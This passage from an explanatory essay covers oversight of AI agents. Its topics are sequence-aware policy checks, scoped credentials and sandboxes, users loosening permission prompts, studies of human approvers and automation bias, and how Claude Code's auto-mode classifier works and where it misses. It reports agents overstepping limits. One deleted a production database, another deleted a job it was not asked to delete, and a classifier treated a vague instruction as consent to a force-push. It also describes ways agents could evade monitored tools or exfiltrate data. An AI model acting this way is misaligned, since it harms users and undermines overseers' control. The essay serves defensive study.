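| Every change is traceable and can be replayed | Medium to high | Records made during the run, kept for later review |
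| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Careful design of the ranking, audits and human review |

The company could try to turn fairness into a definite rule, for example that no supplier may receive more than 40% of orders. Software could enforce that limit, but it is not the same as fairness, because a supplier with 20% of orders might still have a good complaint about how the agent ranked it. Koch suggests asking whether each such translation keeps the meaning of the original aim or narrows it into something misleading.

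Koch tested the method only on this invented case and calls the criteria heuristics. The requirement that the interruption be tolerable is the most open to dispute. A company in a hurry can call almost any approval gate intolerable unless a regulator has already settled the question, as some have for automated trading. The test is more useful for exposing promises that no check can enforce. If a company says its software ensures fair rankings, Koch's criteria give an auditor good reason to ask what the software measures.

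### Single actions and whole sequences

Most permissions concern one action at a time, such as sending email or reading the customer database. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an agent with both permissions can leak the database by reading records and then emailing them, even though each action is legitimate on its own.

A check can enforce a rule about a sequence of actions if it records the relevant part of the past. Schneider's simplest example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The check needs to record only whether the system has read a file. It allows messages until the first read and refuses them afterwards.

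Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, the step it proposes, and a record shared among all the organisation's agents. The function returns a probability that the proposed step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. They argue that in practice the software rarely needs the full history and can usually rely on a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the task, and the number of steps so far.

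The shared record matters when several agents work together, because a check that follows only one agent can miss a breach they commit jointly. Suppose one agent at a bank advises clients on a confidential merger and another trades shares. If the advisory agent reads the merger documents and then passes a task to the trading agent, the two may together breach the barrier between their departments even though each stays within its own permissions.

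Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies by calculating the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the separate probabilities, the total is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Ten policies that each return 5% combine to about 40%, so together they could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The calculation treats the policies as independent, although several may be reacting to the same feature of the action. According to the paper, which contains no experiments, nobody yet has the data to turn such scores into reliable probabilities. A yes-or-no rule, such as the one about the director's approval, avoids this problem.

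Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built and tested Tether, which checks the sequence of commands an agent runs on a computer. In their main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not send out a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the same file, then repeats exactly the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because by then it has labelled the report as sensitive. A rule that examined only the command would have to allow both uploads or refuse both.

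A command's effects often can't be predicted from its text, because it may start a program that does many other things. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the operations the command requests from the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

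If a program reads one file and then writes to another, Tether also treats information as having moved between them, even if none did. Schneider's analysis explains why a monitor needs some rule like this. Whether the second file reveals anything about the first depends on what the program would have written if the first had been different, and a monitor that watches only one run cannot observe that. It can only enforce a stricter rule, which will sometimes stop harmless work.

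In Sistla and colleagues' tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped only 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Two kinds of attack were outside that scope. The first kind involved systems that Tether could not trace in detail, such as databases and background services, although it can block all access to them. The second kind broke no rule about moving data or using privileges. It would presumably include an agent deliberately putting a mistake into a program it had permission to edit.

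### Credentials, sandboxes and organisation-wide settings

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. A scoped credential applies this to an agent by limiting what the outside system will accept from it. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete a database. A limit in the credential still works when the company's own harness fails.

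Software can request permission for a single transaction under the IETF's *RFC 9396*, a standard from the body that develops many of the internet's protocols. Its example specifies a payment of €123.50, the merchant and the merchant's account. A company whose bank supported the standard could use it to obtain a credential for the £40,000 invoice alone. An agent with that credential could not pay anyone else, whereas one with general permission to "make payments" could pay any account.

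The company can also split the authority to pay, so that the agent's credential can only prepare a payment and the director's credential is needed to release it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. As long as the agent cannot use the director's credential, it cannot pay without the director, even if it finds a flaw in the harness.

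A sandbox is an isolated environment that confines the effects of an agent's commands, often to a copy of the real files. It suits work that the company can inspect before accepting, such as changes to a program. It helps less with payments, because the sandbox can't copy the supplier's bank account. It has to hold the payment request until a person or another system decides whether to release it.

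*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety research, describes these controls as layers. It lists scoped credentials, permissions for each tool, spending caps, sandboxes and trial runs, with human approval for irreversible actions. The layers are useful because they fail in different ways. A spending cap still limits the loss if a director approves a forged invoice, and the director may notice a suspicious payment well under the cap.

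Organisation-wide settings determine who can change these controls. If each employee configures an agent separately, any of them can weaken the company's rule by choosing looser settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes settings that let an administrator choose the mode in which everyone's sessions start, or disable auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

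Some organisation-wide rules are weaker than their names suggest. In auto mode, a company can add "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve even if a user asks for them. But Anthropic says a user can still run such an action by leaving auto mode or typing the command themselves. This may be reasonable when the user is a developer working on their own project. To stop its staff as well as its agents, a company would need to set a limit in the credential or the outside system.

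### Other routes to the same action

A pre-execution check works only if it covers every route to the action. Schneider's ban on sending messages works only if the monitor detects every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Engineers can at least examine an ordinary program's code and list the routes, but an agent that can write and run programs can create new ones. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that the company monitors.

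They distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the checking software and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can proceed without the check. Only enforced compliance provides a guarantee, and that guarantee holds only if the agent cannot act outside the environment the company controls. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting the agent's ability to run code or confining it to a sandbox. Sistla and colleagues make a similar assumption by excluding sandbox escapes and attacks on the core of the operating system.

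The company in the payment example can close most of the routes by storing the only credential that authorises payments in a separate payment service, which runs the check and which the agent cannot modify. The agent's files and web browser contain no copy of the credential. If the agent writes its own program to contact the bank, the bank refuses the payment because the program lacks the credential. The company does not have to predict every program the agent might write, as long as it keeps the credential out of the agent's reach.

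An agent could still cause a payment through someone who can make one. For example, it could email an accounts clerk to say that an invoice is overdue, and the clerk could pay it by hand. No check on the agent's tools covers this, so the approval rule has to apply to the clerk's payments too.

### How users loosen the settings

Users often remove checks that slow them down. Claude Code has traditionally asked for permission before running commands, but users can write allow-rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands, by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

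Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any command, and that another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python. The wording doesn't make fully clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. A Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to a website, so Anthropic considers a rule allowing Python essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

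Users can also avoid the prompts without writing a rule. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode, where the permission prompt provided no control. "Don't ask again" is a modern version of the remembered check that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. The user approves one command, and the software applies that answer to later commands in situations the user has not considered.

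Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most of the prompts with auto mode, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly the prompts worked. The data also come from programmers using a coding tool, who may be more willing to change settings than accounts staff. Still, the figures are counts of what users did, and they fit what security engineers have long expected. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles so that people would apply protections routinely and correctly. Koch predicts that people will bypass any check that makes a system unusable.

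Auto mode reverses part of this loosening. While it is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Companies can also loosen controls gradually. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial firms that introduced agents as cautious pilots, then relaxed the confirmation requirements and raised the limits in small steps. Eventually the agents had the powers of a high-risk system but were still governed as a pilot, although nobody had decided that they should be. A finance department could easily do the same with the approval threshold, raising it from £10,000 to £20,000 in a busy month and to £50,000 before the director's holiday. The £40,000 payment would then go through without approval, even though the check was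 working as designed. To prevent this, the company can require a second person to approve any change to the threshold, and deny the power to change it to employees who are waiting for payments to go out.

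## Do people catch the dangerous action when asked to approve it?

An approval gate protects a company only if the approver notices what is wrong. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor inserted one dangerous command into the permission prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 of them refused it.

### Anthropic's test

The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study, and worked in an environment built for it rather than on their own projects. Anthropic says they knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

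Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode's AI classifier. This automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

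| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped by only slightly more than half a percentage point.

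Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful. Perhaps these missed commands also looked harmless to people. The 89.6% may be slightly too high, since people who know that software is also checking may read less carefully.

These figures leave out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would score 100% on this test but be useless, so a full comparison would also count the safe commands that each reviewer stopped.

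### How far does the result carry?

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command, and may know the project well enough to notice what doesn't belong. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than they would in their usual work.

A small financial stake may not make people much better at checking an AI's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could win a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus had no consistent effect on their performance. It was only 75 pence, so this is weak evidence about people who could lose a company's data by approving the wrong action.

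Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may come from differences between testers. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. The test also covered only one kind of event, an obviously dangerous command in a coding session. A changed account number on an invoice looks less alarming but is easier to check against a record.

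An independent repeat would be valuable because Anthropic had a product decision to defend. But even if real stakes tripled the refusal rate, people would approve about six in ten dangerous commands, still too many to be reassuring.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less directly. In May and June 2026, the company examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is imperfect because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work, and because a model graded the harm.

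### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the figure is also compatible with excellent oversight. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command and approves the rest will approve 99.9% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%.

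A lower approval rate would not prove that people were catching dangerous actions either. The 3% of prompts that users refuse could all be for commands that were slow, badly timed or not what they wanted. Measuring whether people catch dangerous actions requires knowing which actions were dangerous and counting how people responded to those. Anthropic could do this because it had planted a dangerous command.

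The same ambiguity arises outside coding. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed with good advice or accepted whatever the system recommended.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to let an agent act. The practitioners' scrutiny varied with the risk of the action, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A harness that offers to stop asking after ten approvals in a row may therefore give an agent permanent permission for actions the user approved only because they were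 tired.

Users object much more often when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. This doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. A plan can also look harmless and still lead to a dangerous action. PocketOS's agent set out to fix a credential mismatch, and few people would have objected to that.

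### Approving less and interrupting more

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was above 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop").

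This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate is not evidence that users noticed more dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

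Interrupting also works only if the person is quick enough. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the longest more than 45 minutes. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a developer who glanced at the screen once a minute could easily have missed it.

The February study also examined 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. It found some kind of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mistakenly labeled them as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

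Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, which such rules would make less attractive, but its own test supports the argument. The argument is weaker for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, because stepping in afterwards is too late. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can test the result before releasing it. A finance director, for example, can't test a bank transfer before sending it.

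### Evidence from outside coding

The case against relying on human approval predates AI agents. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that all three approaches assumed people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most of the research contradicted.

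People sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes overrule it when they should not. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Green concluded that giving someone the power to overrule a system does not ensure that they will use it well.

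The first kind of error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that found one of the largest effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

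Other experiments give much smaller numbers, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 cases, or about 7%. That 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only cases where it was wrong. Under time pressure, the experts did not give way more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

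Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

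Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. People who can identify the aircraft themselves need less advice, so skill at the underlying job may explain much of the result. This is a reason for companies to have someone who knows the suppliers approve invoices.

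Beck and colleagues found that people caught some kinds of error much more often than others. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure. An approver may likewise notice a mistyped amount but miss that the company never owed the money.

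The experiment closest to everyday use of agents had a more encouraging result than Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of them.

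Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 67.6%. But they did worse on some serious items. For example, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

These people may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they read descriptions in plain language instead of commands, because they answered only 18 prompts, or because more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. Bad requests are much rarer in ordinary work, and people tend to become less vigilant when they seldom find anything wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

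### The person who takes the blame

Critics say human approval can do harm even when it fails to stop anything, because it supplies someone to blame. Green argued that oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a faulty system onto the junior staff who operate it. The policies also make such systems easier to adopt, since officials can promise that a person will catch the mistakes.

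The EDPS calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of the EDPS's cases shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the distraction had prevented the driver from acting in time, and that Uber's system did too little to ensure that the driver was paying attention. The driver plainly behaved badly, but Uber had relied on a person to pay constant attention to a car that usually drove itself.

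In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task".

In Anthropic's test, 910 of 1,053 people approved the dangerous command. When most people make the same mistake in the same position, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the approval process. The same would be true if the finance director approved the payment to the fraudster's account after answering 60 other requests that afternoon, even though the log would show the director's approval and the company could call it human error.

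If accountability affects how carefully people check, as the *International AI Safety Report* suggests, relieving approvers of all responsibility could make review worse. It seems fair to hold the director responsible for ignoring a clear warning if the company provided it and allowed enough time to read it.

### Can better review work?

Defenders of human review reply that most of these failures come from badly designed review. They would give people fewer, larger decisions, with the context and time to judge them and the authority to refuse.

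A rough calculation shows why the number of decisions matters. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. Suppose a company's agents send the finance director 300 requests a day:

- At 8 seconds each, the director needs 40 minutes. That is enough to read a short description, but not to open the invoice and compare the account number with the supplier's file.
- If a proper check takes three minutes, 300 requests need 900 minutes, or 15 hours.
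- If the director has one hour a day for approvals, there is time to check 20 requests properly.

The company therefore has to choose the 20. It might ask the director to approve payments above £10,000, first payments to new suppliers and changes of bank details, and leave the rest to software checks and spending limits.

Giving the director a shorter list can be safer even if the list misses some bad requests. Suppose the director would catch 5% of bad requests when answering all 300, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, and 60% of those on a list of only 20, roughly as Yan's participants did. The director would catch more with the shorter list if it contained more than one in 12 of the bad requests, because 5% is a twelfth of 60%. The two rates come from very different tasks, so this only illustrates the trade-off. Bad requests left off the list get no human review.

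*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a model of a reviewer who tires. It argues that a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day for review can be less safe than one that sends five. The results come from modelling, not an experiment with people, but they fit the fall that Anthropic measured. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is easier for someone who has not already answered 100 trivial prompts.

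Letting people write their own rules does not necessarily reduce the burden. Yan had a second group of 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action, yet they reported a high degree of control. Seventeen approved at least one action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

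The information in a prompt can matter as much as the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" does not show the code in the file. For the £40,000 payment, a useful screen would show the new account number beside the old one, along with the source of the change.

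The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, so that they are less likely to be influenced by it. It also cites research in which people who had experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving. When Beck and colleagues required participants to correct each figure they marked as wrong, participants marked fewer. Requiring a written reason for refusals but not for approvals could easily have the same effect.

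Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the director refuses a payment to the new account but the agent can try other routes, the director may have to spot the same fraud several times.

Whether people use their authority to refuse depends on what happens to them when they do. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A finance director whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has a reason to approve a suspicious payment, even if company policy is to stop it.

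Companies can also add a second approver, which the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems. If two approvers each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, together they catch only about 25%. In practice they may catch fewer because they miss the same requests, especially if the second person can see that the first has approved. The EDPS describes a version in which each person decides without knowing the other's answer.

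Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit its case for public review and approval. It seems reasonable to ask the same of companies, at least for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

A company could collect that evidence with a method used in X-ray screening, where software inserts realistic but fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments, then tells the operators whether they spotted them. The company could plant invoices with altered account numbers in the director's queue and have the harness block them even if the director approves them. After a few months it would know its own catch rate and would not have to rely on one from a study of programmers. If the director missed nine out of ten planted invoices, the company could hardly blame the director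 alone for missing a real one.

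## Can another AI do the approving, and is that still human oversight?

If people approve most of what an agent asks to do, a company could have a second AI model review the requests instead. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, works this way, and Anthropic has published the mode's design and error rates.

### How auto mode works

Most actions never reach the second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three groups:

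- Some pass by rule. These include tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and narrow types of command that the user has chosen to allow.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the developer can check them later in the project's version history.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. This group includes most typed commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

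The classifier is itself a Claude model. Its instructions contain more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logging. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block that, because the job might belong to someone else.

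The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action was safe, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. Without this context, the classifier cannot tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

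The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower second stage is rarely needed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user present ended at that point. Anthropic's current documentation says that such a run continues, but without the blocked action.

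### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' work, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
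| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for safety and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The test therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

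Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous:

- The classifier blocks 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 40.
- It misses 17% of the 20 dangerous actions, so 3 or 4 pass and 16 or 17 do not.

The classifier blocks about 57 actions, and roughly seven in ten of those blocks are false alarms. If only two of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 96% of the blocks would be false alarms, even though the classifier was just as accurate. The first stage alone would let through one or two of the 20 dangerous actions, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 unnecessary blocks but lets through about two more dangerous actions.

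In this illustration, the 20 dangerous actions are invented, and the two error rates come from different datasets, not from the same stream of work. If the 20 actions were data leaks like Anthropic's synthetic ones, about one would pass.

Testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous actions. A reviewer with the same refusal rate would let through about 17 of the 20. But a careful reviewer could do better than the classifier, and Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action.

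### Consent to what?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one earlier action as covering a similar new one.

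Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but as of March it had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The rule in its current documentation is stricter. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code to overwrite, so "You can force-push" is no longer enough. An approval normally covers one action.

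These rules are still instructions to a model, so the classifier can misapply them. It can also lose a restriction, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did. If a user says "don't push" and compaction later removes that message, the classifier no longer has it. For anyone who needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces.

A company that used a classifier to approve payments could face the same problem. Suppose the finance director tells an agent to "settle up with the supplier", and the agent requests a £40,000 payment to an account the director has never seen. The classifier might reasonably block the payment because the director named neither the amount nor the account, or it might treat the message as consent. A software check that compares the payment with a signed approval record would block it because the account numbers differ, without having to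 interpret the message.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objects to relying on AI for such protection because the same input can produce different answers. Willison would rather run coding agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. This is a good argument for putting firm limits in ordinary software. But a sandbox that lets an agent delete files cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular file deleted, and someone has to reconfigure it whenever the agent needs a new kind of access. A company can use both, with the sandbox limiting the damage from the classifier's mistakes.

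### Changes since March

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. It is now the usual starting mode on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The default classifier model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

Anthropic has also given the classifier more information, such as whether the code has unsaved changes when a command could discard them. New rules cover which sensitive information an agent may share and with whom.

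Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested some of these revisions by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks from a set that Anthropic never had access to, so it had not simply learned the examples. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would likely do unprompted, so the 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate for real overreaching actions. The March figures describe an earlier version of the system, and the current miss rate for real overreaching actions could be higher or lower.

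### The case for earlier oversight

Defenders of delegated approval say people still make the important decisions, just earlier. A developer who cannot read 300 commands a day can decide once that no agent may access the customer database, and review the few cases the software sends back.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in most detail in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary answers email and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier appointment, but over a week most of the declined requests come from students who wanted supervision. The head would object to that pattern but might well have approved each refusal.

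Under one proposal, the person in charge writes an agenda for the agent before it starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Afterwards the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For example, the head of a group might add that students' requests take priority over journalists'.

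This is an advantage over approving one action at a time, because a finance director who approves payments individually could easily miss that the agent always pays large suppliers on time and small ones late. Baum and colleagues describe advance oversight as a complement to intervention during the work, not as a reason to abolish approval. Under their proposal, the agenda determines when a person must step in.

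Some developers and safety researchers would reduce the number of approvals as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for frequent actions whose results someone checks. It is riskier for rare, high-stakes actions, because an agent can complete thousands of small payments correctly without showing how it would handle a changed account number on a large one. An agent's record can also make it look more reliable than it is, because mistakes that nobody finds are counted as successes.

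### Can people still intervene?

Auto mode roughly implements each part of such an agenda. A company sets which systems the classifier trusts and what it blocks, the user is brought in after repeated blocks, and people can see a list of denied actions. Whether this amounts to human oversight depends on what people can do with these features.

According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, but does not have to take part in every decision. By that standard, handing approvals to the classifier in auto mode does not by itself end human oversight. The developer has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and can still interrupt the agent.

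A developer who is asleep cannot intervene while an agent is acting. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have finished code changes ready for review by morning. Engineers can then reject bad code before anyone uses it, but if an agent had sent confidential data to an outside website overnight, they could only find out afterwards.

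A more basic limitation of auto mode is that only blocked actions count towards returning control to people. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows raises no alarm and doesn't appear in the list of denied actions, yet the three or four such actions in the example of 10,000 matter most. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to accumulate 20 blocks, so many sessions will end without control returning to a person. People handle only the exceptions that the classifier recognises. To find the dangerous actions it missed, a company would have to sample the actions it allowed, or plant test cases as it might for a human approver.

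It is also not entirely clear that people set the policy, because Claude Code can draft much of it. It scans the project and the commands from recent sessions, then proposes a list of trusted systems and sometimes new rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole but can edit individual entries afterwards. Someone who accepts the draft without reading it is still approving by reflex, but that approval now affects every later action instead of just one.

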